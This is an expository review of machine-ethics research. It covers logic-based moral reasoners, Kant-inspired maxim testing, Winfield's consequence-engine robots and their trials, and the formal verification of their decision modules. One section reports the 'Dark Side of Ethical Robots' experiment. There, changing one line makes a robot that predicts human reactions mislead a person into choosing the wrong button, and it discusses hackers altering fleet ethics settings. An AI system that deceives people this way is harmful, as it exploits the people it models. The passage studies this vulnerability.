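The gun simulations rely on more difficult inputs. Bringsjord and colleagues state that the AI must be able to find out what the person holding the gun intends, which is often unclear even to other people at the scene. One of the main axioms forbids preventing another human from achieving their goals unless double effect overrides it. The prover would apply this axiom literally, even to outbidding someone at an auction.

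The simulations are also narrower than the aircraft checks, because each tests one action in one situation, not every execution of a program. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord state a stronger property, that every action an agent takes in a given situation complies with the doctrine, but they report no proof of it for an actual system. This version of DCEC can't express that an agent complies in every situation, because that would require quantifying over formulas.

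### A version without beliefs or intentions

A simpler logic can reach the same verdicts on the trolley problem. In *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015) used a simplified event calculus and answer set programming, in which a solver finds the sets of conclusions that satisfy all the rules of a program. They wanted the program to do the moral reasoning instead of the programmer. In an earlier system by Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya, the programmer settled the moral question in advance by labelling each killing as intentional or unintentional in the description of the case.

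Berreby and colleagues instead start by describing the world without reference to ethics. A train stands at the start of the main track, with five people further along it, one person on a side track and another on a bridge. The agent can either switch the train or push the person off the bridge. When the train reaches people on its track, a crash occurs that kills them and stops the train.

The program then works out which events cause or prevent others. One event prevents a second if it removes something the second needs, everything else the second needs is in place, and the second does not happen. A separate ethical layer marks an event as undesirable if it violates a right. One of its rules forbids any action that causes an undesirable event which in turn prevents another undesirable event.

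Pushing breaks this rule because the crash that kills the person from the bridge prevents the crash with the five. Switching satisfies the rule because the five are saved by the switch, and the crash on the side track plays no part in saving them. The solver therefore returns switching as the only permissible choice. If the numbers on the two tracks are reversed, switching is also impermissible, because it would kill more people than it saved.

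This program treats using a harm as a means and intending it as the same thing, so a single set of rules covers both conditions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord object that the approach is extensional and that extensional systems can produce contradictions when they deal with knowledge or intention. The objection has limited force against this program, which doesn't represent knowledge or intention at all. It therefore avoids the problem about the knife, but it also can't distinguish the two cars that hit the dog. Berreby and colleagues list intention as something they still need to express, partly to study triple effect.

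The simpler language does have an advantage when no proof is found. With a fixed number of people, track sections and moments, the solver has only finitely many possibilities to check, so given enough time and memory it can establish that no permissible choice exists. A prover for DCEC may have to keep searching.

### Deriving duties from Kant's universal law

All these systems still need someone to supply moral premises, such as a duty to save people or a right to life. Olson doubts that people can enumerate their moral intuitions, and he wants systems to rely less on premises people supply. He also objects that axioms such as "do not harm" ignore the purpose of an action. A rule against harm would forbid a surgeon from cutting into a willing patient unless someone had added an exemption for surgery.

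His alternative formalises Immanuel Kant's principle that we should act only on a maxim we could will as a universal law. A maxim states an action and its purpose. The test imagines a world in which everyone who has that purpose acts in the same way, and asks whether the action would still achieve it. In symbols, if M is the agent's maxim and UL(M) is its universal version,

Γ ⊢ Perm(M) if and only if Γ, Wills(a, UL(M)) ∧ Wills(a, M) ⊬ ⊥

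Here Perm means "is permissible" and ⊥ is a contradiction. So a maxim is permissible if no contradiction follows from willing both the maxim and its universal version. In Olson's main example, Karli wants to promise falsely to repay a loan so that she can travel:

1. In the imagined world, everyone who wants money for travel makes false promises to repay.
2. Somebody else wants money for travel, so there are false promises in that world.
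3. People believe such promises only if nobody breaks them, so nobody believes them.
4. A promise brings in money only if the other person believes it, so Karli's promise would not work.
5. By acting on her maxim, Karli also wills that her promise does work, which is a contradiction.

Her maxim is therefore impermissible, although none of the background facts is about right or wrong. Olson gives similar proofs against murdering a rival for a job and against never helping anyone in order to have more leisure. The surgeon's maxim passes, because operating on willing patients would still save lives if every surgeon did it.

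Two clauses in the work on double effect concern intention, so Olson's complaint that existing systems ignore purposes does not fit it. His complaint about enumerating moral intuitions fits better, since the trolley simulations begin with an obligation to save two people. But his own method depends just as much on having the right facts. If the builders omit the third step above, the prover can't derive the contradiction, and the system judges the false promise permissible. Olson adds a default that treats a maxim as impermissible unless the system can prove it permissible, but this doesn't help here, because the omission makes the maxim seem permissible.

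The third step is also too strong, because it implies that a single broken promise anywhere would stop everyone from believing promises. Olson recognises that promising survives the occasional broken promise and plans to add quantifiers such as "most" and "few".

A harder problem is how to word the maxim. Olson points out that if Karli murders someone, "Karli destroys a collection of cells" is a true description of her act, and the test might allow the act under that description. He accepts that choosing the right description probably still requires moral judgement, so his logic may reduce the need for human moral intuitions without removing it.

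## Winfield's robots: simulating consequences before acting

Alan Winfield's group at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory gave its robots a simulator to predict what an action will lead to, and calls this mechanism a consequence engine. A theorem prover, by contrast, can work out consequences only from facts that somebody has written down.

### From sensing to action

In the design that Winfield and colleagues published in 2014, the engine runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller and repeats the same cycle:

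1. A tracking system reports where the robot and everyone else are and which way they are heading.
2. The engine sets up its simulation to match. The simulation contains a model of the surroundings, a model of each moving party and a copy of the robot's own controller.
3. The engine simulates one possible next action, then the next, until it has tried them all.
4. An evaluator scores how dangerous each outcome is for the robot and for each person.
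5. A separate layer, the safety/ethical logic, applies the ethical rule to the scores and passes the result to the controller, which selects an action.

With its consequence engine switched off, the robot can still drive around, but it can no longer test its actions in advance. In *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (2014), an article for the robotics news site Robohub, Winfield stresses that the engine is a governor. It rules out bad actions and leaves the controller to choose among the rest. Depending on the purpose, "bad" could mean unsafe, unethical or forbidden by an industrial standard.

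The engine restarts every half second, which limits how much it can simulate. The group used Stage, an open-source robot simulator that ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate about 300 seconds in each half second. They chose to look 10 seconds ahead, which left enough time to simulate about 30 possible actions. In 10 seconds, the robots playing people moved about 70 cm, and the robot with the engine could move up to a metre.

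The robots were e-pucks, which are small, simple wheeled machines. Stage ran on a laptop that communicated with the robot over WiFi, and overhead cameras tracked the robots. The hole was a marked-off area, 60 cm square. The group programmed its position into the simulation, so the robot would not have detected the change if somebody had moved it.

### Working the rule on the table

The table lists all the scores, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), for the thought experiment about the robot, the person and the hole.

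| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | the robot is safe, the person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | the robot bumps into the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | the robot is safe, the person falls in |

The rule that sends the robot to the right has two branches. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the engine outputs the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise, it outputs whichever actions are least unsafe for the person. Here her scores differ between actions, so the second branch applies and rules out every action but one, which amounts to choosing that action.

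The rule works on this table, but in other situations it can let the robot wreck itself for no benefit to anyone. Suppose the person is standing still on the robot's right, well away from the hole. Going right would still bump into her and score 4, while the other three actions would score 0 for her. Because her scores differ, the second branch applies again and outputs all three of those actions, including driving straight ahead into the hole. The second branch doesn't take the robot's own danger into account. Filtering the remaining actions by the robot's own score would fix this.

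In *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, the notes to a talk, Winfield (2025) looks back on the work and describes the chosen action as the one with the lowest combined outcome values. This differs from the published rule but gives the same answer here, because the totals are 10, 20, 8 and 10. If going right would destroy the robot, the total for that action would rise from 8 to 14. A robot that minimised the total would then let the person fall, whereas a robot following the published rule would still save her.

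### The weighted sum

Winfield and colleagues gave the e-pucks 30 possible actions instead of four hand-picked ones. Each action was to drive to a point on a grid covering a square metre around the hole and the robot's goal, and some of the points were inside the hole. To score this many actions automatically, they used potential functions, which assign a value to every position. One function draws the robot toward its goal. A stronger one draws it toward anyone the simulation shows to be in danger, and is zero when nobody is.

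In their 2015 paper on the engine, Dennis and colleagues, including Winfield, describe each action's score as a weighted sum of how close the action takes the robot to the goal, whether it endangers the robot, whether a human is in danger, and how close it takes the robot to the humans. The robot performs the action with the highest score.

Suppose, ignoring the pull toward people in danger, that reaching the goal earns 1 point, stopping to intercept someone earns 0.2 because it makes less progress, and a person's fall subtracts 100. Driving on while she falls scores 1 − 100 = −99, so the robot intercepts her. With a penalty this large, no amount of progress toward the goal can make up for a fall. Dennis and colleagues report that the group chose weights with this effect. If a fall subtracted only 0.5, driving on would score 0.5, and the robot would leave her to fall. The weights therefore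 contain an ethical judgement about how much a rescue is worth compared with reaching the goal.

This matters for interpreting the experiments, because they tested the weighted sum and not the if-then rule that usually appears beside them.

### One person, then two

Winfield and colleagues ran three trials, with other e-pucks standing in for people. These proxies could avoid obstacles at close range but could not detect the hole.

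In the first trial, the robot was alone. The group placed the goal so that the direct route led into the hole, and the robot steered around the edge every time. They then added a proxy heading straight for the hole. As soon as the engine predicted a fall, the robot left its route and drove into the proxy's path. The proxy's own obstacle avoidance turned it away from the hole, and the robot went on to its goal. The robot saved the proxy in every run. The paper shows the paths from several runs of each trial but does not give the number of runs.

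Winfield and colleagues wanted to report something more interesting than that the robot worked, so they added a second proxy. The two proxies headed for the hole from equal distances at about the same time. In 33 runs, the robot saved one proxy 16 times, both 3 times (9%) and neither 14 times, so it saved at least one in about 58% of runs.

The 14 failures are the most informative result, because the videos showed that the robot had enough time to reach one of the proxies. It would start toward one, detect the danger to the other almost immediately, turn, and reach neither in time. Winfield calls this dithering. The weighted sum did not favor either proxy, and the engine compared the options again every half second, so a small change in position could reverse its choice. The successes depended on noise, because the proxies never started from exactly the same places at exactly the same moment,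 and sometimes the engine detected one danger early enough for the robot to deal with it before the other appeared.

In their slides *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015) explain that the robot effectively has no memory. They consider making it remember its first decision and stick to it, but call this "just as bad". That seems too harsh for their own experiment, where such a robot would probably have saved somebody in most of the 14 failures. It would do worse if the person it was heading for turned away from the hole and the other did not.

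Starting afresh made the robot indecisive with two proxies, but it also made the robot reliable with one. The engine assumes that a proxy will continue in a straight line at its present speed, which is never quite true. Because the engine discards each prediction after half a second, it corrects the error as the robot gets closer.

The failure also shows a limit of checking one decision at a time. Each turn could be as good as any alternative when the robot made it, even though the whole sequence saved nobody. According to *Mechanical Conscience* (2026), consequence engines and governors judge individual actions or short plans. The paper proposes scoring a machine's behaviour over a longer period and keeping a running total of how far it has departed from what is acceptable.

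The group left out a rule for choosing between the proxies because they thought ethicists should set that rule. This is a reasonable division of labour, but without a rule the robot often saved neither proxy, which ethicists would be unlikely to recommend.

### Asimov's laws on a humanoid robot

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, built a new version on the Nao, a small humanoid robot that the Andersons had also used. They based its ethics on Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. A robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, allow a human to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with the other two. They wanted rules that were explicitly about robots and their dealings with people, and they claim no special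 status for these fictional laws.

A second, slower Nao played the human. The arena had two tables, A and B, and the experimenters designated one as dangerous. About once a second, the robot inferred which table the human was heading for from the direction of the human's gaze. It then considered walking to either table or to one of three points on the human's predicted path, ignoring any point it could not reach before the human.

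For each option, the engine predicted where the robot and the human would end up, and gave each of them a safety score

I = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

where d is the distance in metres from the dangerous table. The score is about 0.08 at the table itself, 0.5 at 25 cm and 0.92 at half a metre. If an option keeps the human's safety above 0.75, which means more than about 36 cm from danger, its overall score depends on the robot's own safety and on whether it obeys any order. Otherwise, its overall score is just the human's safety.

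Vanderelst and Winfield ran four experiments, five times each, with the same code throughout.

| Experiment | Situation | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | The robot's goal is B, which is dangerous. The human stays still and gives no order. | went to A instead |
| Obedience | The same, but the human orders it to go to B. | went to B |
| Human safety | The robot's goal is B. The human walks toward A, which is dangerous. | intercepted the human, then went to B |
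| Safety and obedience | The same, but the human orders it to go to B. | intercepted the human, then obeyed |

The results match the laws, including their order of priority. In the human-safety experiment, the robot even went closer to the dangerous table than the human did.

However, the formula does not guarantee that order in every case. Suppose the robot can stop the human only by disobeying a command and standing right beside the dangerous table. The penalty for disobedience is larger than the robot's small remaining safety score, so the rescue scores below zero, while letting the human reach the table scores about 0.08. The robot would therefore rank the rescue lower, although Asimov's laws clearly require it. This conflict did not arise in the experiments because the robot could step in earlier.

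In *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, Winfield (2018) reports that the group also ran the same code with two humans in danger. In three of five runs, the robot, which Winfield calls "pathologically indecisive", set off toward one human and then switched to the other. It did so even though the code was meant to prevent needless switching by requiring the best option to beat the next best by at least 0.2.

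He adds in a footnote that the robot would also favour the slower of two humans, as a side effect of how it selects actions. This is presumably because it ignores any point that a human would reach first, and a slower human leaves it more points to choose from. The group had declined on ethical grounds to write a tie-breaking rule, but this side effect acts as one.

In some experiments, the robot could call out "danger!" before intervening. If the human replied that it understood, the robot reclassified the human from irresponsible to responsible and let it continue. This would help with the engineer on his way down to repair a pipe, because a robot that only blocks people would get in his way.

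### How far a perfect record goes

In 14 runs of the two-proxy trial, the robot saved nobody, although it could have saved somebody. Its perfect record in the single-proxy trials therefore does not show that it always saves a person when it can. The arena, hole and engine were the same in both. The only change was one more e-puck, and the single-proxy results gave no sign that this would matter.

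Even without such a change, a few successful runs are weak evidence that a robot is reliable. A robot that failed 45% of the time would still succeed five times in a row about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05), so five successes out of five can't rule out a 45% failure rate at the usual 95% confidence level. Even if all 33 runs had succeeded, the failure rate could still be almost 9%. Showing that it was below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 runs without a failure. The 58% success rate is also approximate, because 19 successes in 33 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 41% to 73%.

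These calculations assume that future situations will resemble the tested ones, which is the weaker part of the inference. The experimenters programmed both the robot's model of a human and the "human" itself. The Nao's engine modelled the human as walking in a straight line and stopping half a metre from the robot, and the other Nao was programmed to do the same. The "human" walked at about 3 cm per second, compared with the robot's 8. The e-puck rescues likewise relied on the proxy turning away. In his 2025 notes, Winfield acknowledges that the score of 4 for a collision stood for obstacle avoidance without a collision. A pedestrian looking at her phone might instead walk into the robot, or step around it and continue into the hole.

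Winfield also describes an experiment in which the other party was less predictable. Two robots, each with its own consequence engine, approached each other head-on. They passed smoothly in four of five runs. In the other run, each predicted that the other would go straight on, and each turned into the other's path, like two people trying to pass on a pavement. They soon recovered, but a robot trying to stop somebody from falling has less time to correct a wrong prediction.

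The trials were still useful because they tested the whole loop with real motors, delays and noise. They also revealed the dithering, which depended on the timing of successive decisions and would have been missed by checking only whether the robot picked the best-scoring action each time.

### What Winfield claims for his robots

In *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (Robohub, 2015), Winfield argues that ethics based on consequences is the easiest kind to build into a robot, because a simulator can estimate consequences. He finds it much harder to see how to build a robot that follows duties or has virtues.

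This is partly right. A simulator can predict where a person will end up without anyone having to write a rule for each situation, but it can't determine how bad that outcome is for her, so people had to supply the values 0, 4 and 10. The Andersons' programs and the deontic cognitive event calculus also show that machines can reason with duties, although people have to describe the situation in terms the program can use. The humanoid robot's formula includes a duty too, since the robot gains points for obeying an order regardless of what the order achieves.

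The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper read the 2014 paper and gave the robot a limited endorsement. She thought any plausible moral theory must pay some attention to consequences, so the robot takes account of one kind of moral consideration. But she did not think this showed that it could choose the right action all things considered.

Winfield believes his robot is an explicit ethical agent in Moor's sense, because it predicts outcomes and applies a rule to them. But it can't choose its rules or justify its decisions afterwards, so he does not consider it a full ethical agent. In the World Economic Forum's *How to build an ethical robot* (2016), he calls it an "ethical zombie", which behaves ethically only because somebody programmed it to.

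In his 2025 notes, Winfield describes the single-proxy trial as, to the best of his knowledge, the world's first demonstration of an explicitly ethical robot. Yet in a 2017 paper, he and Vanderelst credit the Andersons with a robot that had limited moral principles in 2010, and the Andersons make a similar claim for their robot.

### Changing one line

Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, showed how easily somebody could turn the same machinery against the person it is meant to help. They adapted the shell game, in which a swindler hides a ball under one of several cups and the victim bets on which. A Nao playing the human had to walk to one of two buttons without knowing which was correct. The other robot, which had this information, could do nothing, walk to either button or point at either one. Its engine assumed that the human would follow its advice.

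The engine scored the robot and the human separately, by how far each would end up from the incorrect button. One line of code turned the two scores into the number the robot maximised. The experimenters changed only this line and ran each version three times for each of the human's initial choices.

| Version | What it maximises | Human heads for the correct button | Human heads for the incorrect button |
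|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | the human's score | does nothing | points to the correct button, and the human switches |
| Competitive | its own score | takes the correct button and blocks the human | takes the correct button, and the human carries on |
| Aggressive | minus the human's score | points to the incorrect button, and the human switches | does nothing |

The aggressive robot gains nothing from its advice. It differs from the ethical robot by a minus sign, and it is effective because it predicts the human's reactions equally well. Reversing the ranking of the aircraft agent's concerns would do similar damage.

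Vanderelst and Winfield were not surprised by this, but they took it seriously. An unscrupulous manufacturer could add subtle unethical behaviour for profit. If the ethical settings are adjustable, a user or support engineer could choose bad ones, deliberately or by mistake. They worried most about hackers, who might alter the settings of a whole fleet of driverless cars. Encrypting the rules would help. So would making the robot confirm them with a secure server and run without them if the check failed. But they doubted either measure would stop a determined attacker.

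In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), Winfield writes that two years earlier he had thought the benefits of ethical robots outweighed the risks, but was no longer sure. He doubted that it was wise to put ethical decision-making into safety-critical machines such as driverless cars. In his contribution to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), he argues that holding a robot's ethics in a few lines of code creates a single point of vulnerability. He was still cautious in 2025, when he noted that no ethical robots were in real-world use and expected none for some years.

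Leaving out the ethical rule would leave most of this risk in place. The aggressive robot is dangerous because it can predict what people will do, and robots that work among people need some of that ability to avoid bumping into them. An attacker who found a good predictor but no ethical rule would only have to write a short rule of their own.

Keeping the ethics in one place also makes it easier to verify, a reason Vanderelst and Winfield gave for the design in 2017. But engineers would still need a way to confirm that nobody had changed the code after it was verified.

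## Formally verifying the consequence engine

Trials of Winfield's robots do not establish what the engine would do in untested situations. In 2015, Dennis, Winfield and colleagues set out to check its decisions exhaustively. Their model checker, AJPF, works on Java systems, but the e-pucks' engine was a Python program that mixed the ethical scoring with the ordinary choice of where to drive, so they wrote a new engine. They built the whole prototype in less than a week.

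### Rebuilding the engine

The new engine runs two rules in turn:

1. **Model applicable actions.** The engine simulates every action the robot could take now and attaches the predicted outcomes to it, such as "human, hole" or "robot, collision".
2. **Evaluate outcomes.** The engine keeps only the actions with the ethically best outcomes.

People supply two settings for the second rule. A precedence order lists the types of party whose safety matters, with humans first and robots second. A severity map *f* gives each outcome a whole number. For each action *a*, the engine adds up the severities of all the outcomes it predicts for humans:

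H(a) = Σ f(o), over every predicted outcome o for a human

The consequence engine keeps only the actions with the lowest total. From these, it keeps only those with the lowest total for robots. If more than one action remains, the robot's ordinary controller picks the one that brings the robot closest to its goal.

This example of a selection uses the scores from the thought experiment: 0 for safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall. The hole is straight ahead of the robot, and a person is standing still on the robot's right, well away from the hole. In this case, the if-then rule of 2014 could let the robot drive into the hole for no reason.

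| Action | Total for humans | First filter | Total for robots | Second filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | keep | 0 | keep |
| Straight ahead | 0 | keep | 10 | drop |
| Ahead right | 4 | drop | | |
| Stand still | 0 | keep | 0 | keep |

The second filter removes the option in which the robot needlessly falls into the hole. The robot then moves ahead and to the left if that brings it closer to its goal than standing still. If the person is walking toward the hole instead, the first filter leaves only the move to the right, in which the robot collides with the person, as in the original thought experiment.

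### Adding up harm across people

The precedence order ranks types of party, not individuals, so the engine adds up the harm to everyone of the same type. This has an odd result when a bump scores 4 and a fall into the hole scores 10. The engine would let one person fall to avoid bumping into three, because three bumps total 12. It would still accept two bumps, which total 8, to prevent a fall.

Probably nobody wanted this, since a score of 10 meant a fatal outcome. Winfield's group had chosen the numbers for a scenario with one person, where they never had to be added.

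Dennis and colleagues had a good reason to add up the outcomes for each human, though. The Verifiable Autonomy project's *Developing an Ethical Consequence Engine* (2014), an open lab notebook, records that an earlier version judged each action by its worst outcome for any human. If one of two people was bound to fall, every action scored 10, so the scores did not favour saving the other. Dennis changed the rule to a sum on 1 October 2014. In her small simulated world, this cut the probability that the first person fell from 0.125 to 0.

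Judging by the worst outcome can lead the robot to abandon someone it could save, and adding up the severities can lead it to let one person fall to spare several others a bump. The aircraft agent's method of comparing plans would avoid both faults, because it would rank one fall as better than two and any number of bumps as better than one fall. Raising the severity of a fall would also work if the builders know how many people may be present, since with *n* people that severity has to exceed 4*n*.

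### A world of 25 squares

AJPF can explore every execution only if the robot's world is finite. Dennis and colleagues therefore replaced the laboratory floor with a 5 by 5 grid with the hole in the middle. The robot and two people, H1 and H2, start in a column along one side. At each step, the robot can move to any square, and each person has a 50% chance of moving toward the hole. The hole blocks the robot's direct route to its goal, so the robot needs at least two moves to get there.

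For each possible move, the program lists the squares on the straight line from the robot to its destination. It predicts a fall if the line crosses the hole and a collision if the line crosses a person. It also predicts a fall for anyone standing next to the hole.

The model checker confirmed that the robot always reaches its goal, but it could not confirm that nobody ever falls into the hole, because in some executions somebody does. In one of them, H2 is next to the hole and the robot is on the opposite side. The straight line to H2 runs through the hole, so the robot would fall in before reaching H2.

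Dennis and colleagues then verified a narrower property. They had the simulated world report when a person was in danger and when the robot had a safe path to that person. For H1, the property is

□((B danger(H1) ∧ B path_to(H1)) → □¬B fallen(H1))

If the robot ever believes that H1 is in danger and that it has a safe path to H1, it never afterwards believes that H1 has fallen in. The printed formula closes the first bracket before the arrow, presumably by mistake. Taken literally, it would cover only executions in which H1 is in danger at every moment. No such executions exist, because nobody is in danger at the start, so the formula would be true however the robot behaved.

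The same property holds for H2, even though the robot can go to only one person when both are in danger. Nobody is in danger at the robot's first move, so it goes to the safe square nearest its goal, which is always the same far corner. From there, the hole is between the robot and H2. Whenever both people are in danger, the robot therefore has no safe path to H2, and the property applies only when it has one.

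The property holds for H2 partly because the robot has already put itself where it can't help. The paper acknowledges that the result would have been different if the robot had picked at random among squares equally close to the goal. It also lists the underlying weakness as a limit of the engine, which evaluates one action at a time and so can't detect when a harmless move will leave only bad ones afterwards.

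### The probability of a fall

Dennis and colleagues exported the grid model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. They report that H1 never falls into the hole and that H2 falls in with a probability of 0.71875.

The second figure appears to be the wrong way round. The notebook contains the original query and output, and the query for H2 was

P=? [ G (!brobothuman2hole) ]

The exclamation mark means "not", and the long name stands for the robot's belief that H2 is in the hole. According to PRISM's manual page *The P operator*, G means that a condition remains true at every state along a path. PRISM therefore calculated the probability that H2 *never* falls. The answer was 0.71875, both before and after the change to adding up harm, so the probability of a fall was 0.28125, or about 28%. The other queries in the same file use F, for "eventually", so it would have been easy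 to read this one the same way. A later run with a different query could have produced the same number, but that would be quite a coincidence.

The mistake doesn't affect the proofs, but it shows that a correct calculation can still lead to a wrong claim if somebody misreads the property. There was little reason to suspect the number on its own. The paper attributes the "high chance" of H2 falling to the robot's move into the far corner, which would explain 28% just as well as 72%, since H1 never falls.

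The grid predicts the physical robots' results poorly with either figure. With the corrected figure, both people survive in about 72% of executions, but the e-puck saved both proxies in only 9% of its runs. Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the crude grid, where the robot can get anywhere in one step. The proxies also headed steadily for the hole, whereas the people in the grid occasionally take a random step.

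A robot on this grid can move anywhere in one step, so it also can't get stuck halfway, dithering between two proxies. That was the e-pucks' worst fault, and no check on this grid could have found it. In a note on the project's website, Dennis and colleagues described the work as "only preliminary" and the scenario for their proof of correct selection as "very abstract".

### Checking the engine without the grid

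That proof concerned the engine on its own, which the team gave four unnamed actions. For each action, the checker could include or leave out any of four outcomes: a human in the hole, the robot in the hole, a human in a collision and the robot in a collision. This gives 16 sets of outcomes for each action and 16⁴ = 65,536 combinations across the four actions. According to the notebook of the Verifiable Autonomy project, the first of these properties took almost two hours to verify.

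Dennis and colleagues proved, among other things, that

- if the engine selects an action that it predicts will leave a human in the hole, it predicts the same for every other action; and
- if it selects an action that it predicts will leave the robot in the hole, every other action would leave a human in the hole, leave the robot in the hole or involve a human in a collision.

These results are more useful than the grid results because they don't depend on where anyone is standing. They cover every combination of outcomes the checker could produce, and the engine can be attached to any simulator that supplies outcomes in this form.

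They don't cover the three bumps, however, because each action can have at most one human collision. The total for bumping people therefore never exceeds 4. If the checker could assign three collisions to an action, the first property would be false. The engine would choose an action that dropped one person into the hole, for a total of 10, over actions that bumped three people, for a total of 12.

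Like the aircraft properties, these properties also do not quite capture the intended priorities. Suppose two actions would both bump a person, and one would also drop the robot into the hole. The engine should choose the action that avoids the hole, and it does. But a faulty engine that chose the hole would still satisfy the second property, because the other action would also bump a person. To catch this fault, the property would have to compare the totals or require the alternative to be worse for the human.

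### An ethical layer for a humanoid robot

The e-puck's own program was still unverified. Four years later, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues brought verification much closer to a working robot in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*. They had concluded from the 2015 work that an accurate model of ethical decisions is difficult to extract from Python code when those decisions are tightly embedded in a larger program. They therefore designed the robot's software so that the ethical part could be extracted.

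A typical robot controller chooses goals, breaks them into tasks and breaks the tasks into movements. The new ethical layer sits between tasks and movements and has four modules: a simulator, a planner, a decision module and an event log that the team call an ethical black box. It runs about once a second:

1. The controller proposes tasks. In the experiments, these were always to walk to object A or to object B.
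2. The simulator predicts where each task would take the robot and the human. It assumes that the human is walking in a straight line to one of the objects, doesn't know which objects are dangerous, and will stop half a metre from the robot.
3. If every proposed task would leave the human too close to danger, the decision module calls the planner. The planner adds three new tasks, each of which is to walk to a point on the human's predicted path. The first is the earliest point the robot can reach in time, and the other two are further along.
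4. The simulator tests the new tasks as well, and the decision module selects the best of the whole set.
5. The log records the positions, the predicted distances, the module's beliefs and the rule it applied.

The planner deals with a weakness of governors that can only veto or rank what the controller proposes. The e-pucks avoided this weakness by testing a whole grid of destinations, which is feasible in a small arena but not in most real settings.

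The decision module is a small BDI agent that uses Asimov's laws, again only as a convenient test. It prefers one task to another by comparing them in this order:

1. how far the human would be from danger (the first law);
2. how close the robot would get to where a human has ordered it to go (the second law);
3. how far the robot would be from danger (the third law);
4. a practical consideration, which is a shorter walk if the human is close to danger and a longer wait at the meeting point if not.

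A shorter walk makes the robot less likely to fall over, and a longer wait allows for errors in the predicted timing. A later comparison matters only if the tasks tie on the earlier ones. Each of the first three comparisons has a threshold, and two tasks also tie if both meet it. In most of the trials, the threshold for danger was 1.5 metres, so leaving the human 1.6 metres from a dangerous object counted as equal to leaving them three metres away. Bremner and colleagues recognise that the thresholds are part of the robot's ethics, because they determine when a difference in safety stops mattering.

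This order of priorities replaces the formula that Vanderelst and Winfield used on the earlier humanoid robot, in which the penalty for disobedience could outweigh a rescue. The robot now considers orders only when the tasks are equally safe for humans, so this can no longer happen. The team also gave up the formula because people find a single overall score hard to interpret, and because arbitrary numbers give a model checker far too many states to explore.

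### Five trials

Bremner and colleagues tested the layer on a Nao robot, with a second Nao standing in for the human. In a 3 by 2.5 metre arena, they designated object A as dangerous and object B as safe. The robot being tested walked at about 4 cm per second and the stand-in at about 2 cm per second.

The first four trials repeated Vanderelst and Winfield's experiments, with the practical considerations switched off, and the robot again followed the laws in their order of priority.

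In the log of the third trial, the "human" walked toward A, and the robot compared five tasks: going to A, going to B and walking to each of the three points on the path. Going to A, going to B and walking to the furthest point would each have let the "human" get too close to A. Walking to either of the two nearer points would have kept the "human" far enough away, so those two tasks tied on the first law. Nobody had given an order, so the second law did not apply. Both points would put the robot within 1.5 metres of A, but the nearer one would leave it further from A, so the robot chose that one.

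The robot's predictions of walking times were slightly wrong, so it approached the "human" from the side. In the fifth trial, the team switched on the practical considerations and reduced the danger threshold to one metre. The robot chose the second point, where it expected to wait longer, and met the "human" directly on its path. They met closer to the dangerous object than before, but the extra time made up for the timing errors.

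The paper describes one trial of each kind and presents it as representative of several. These trials show that the layer works on a real robot and that its log is readable. They don't provide a success rate, and none had two people in danger at once, the situation in which both earlier robots had dithered. Asimov's laws don't determine whom a robot should save when it can reach only one of two people.

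### Every combination of labels

Bremner and colleagues wrote software that automatically translates the decision module's Python rules into a form the model checker AJPF can run. AJPF supplies the module with labels, such as "task 1 leaves the human in more danger than task 2", and tries every combination of them without simulating any walking.

For each of the three laws, one task can be better than another, worse or tied. The final consideration can't tie. The module may also believe or not believe that the human is close to danger. Two tasks therefore give 3³ × 2 × 2 = 108 combinations, if we count only the final consideration that applies. The team verified three properties on this case:

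- **First law.** If the module selects task 1, then task 2 would not leave the human in less danger.
- **Second law.** If it selects task 1 although task 2 would bring the robot closer to its ordered destination, then task 2 would leave the human in more danger.
- **Third law.** If it selects task 1 although task 2 would be safer for the robot, then task 2 would be worse for the human or for carrying out the order.

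Each verification took less than a minute on a model with 1,192 states. Some comparisons in the paper's printed formulas are mixed up, but its explanations in words are clear.

Verifying three tasks is much harder because there are three pairs to compare, which gives (3³)³ × 2³ × 2 = 314,928 combinations. The team stopped this verification after a week without a result.

All three properties apply only if the module selects task 1, so a module that never selected anything would satisfy them. The team also tried to show that, given three tasks, the module always selects at least one. The checker, which supplied the labels, soon found a counterexample in which they formed a circle, like the preferences that GenEth's principles allow, so no task was best and the module selected none.

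Real distances can't produce such a circle, because each task has a single number for each comparison. Bremner and colleagues therefore restricted the check to cases where the comparisons were transitive and no two tasks could each beat the other. In these cases, the module always selects a task, and the three properties hold. The model had 1,708,076 states, and checking each law took between 64 and 76 hours.

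The paper treats three tasks as enough because the planner adds three. But the module compares those with the two the controller had already proposed, so the robot in the third trial was choosing among five. The result very probably extends to five, since the rule requires the selected task to beat each of the others individually, but the model checker did not establish this.

The version of the module they checked has a similar small mismatch. It was for cases in which a human has given an order, and it had the practical considerations switched on, but none of the five trials combined a human order with those considerations.

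### From the verified model to the physical robot

Bremner and colleagues believe that theirs is the first formally verified ethical robot, and they add in a footnote that this was in a simple laboratory scenario. It would be more accurate to call it a robot with a formally verified decision module, which is still an advance on the 2015 work.

| | 2015 engine | 2019 ethical layer |
|---|---|---|
| What the checker ran | a new engine, written in Java for the purpose | a model translated automatically from the robot's own Python rules |
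| Did a physical robot use the verified rules? | no, the e-pucks used a weighted sum in a different program | yes, apart from the differences in settings |
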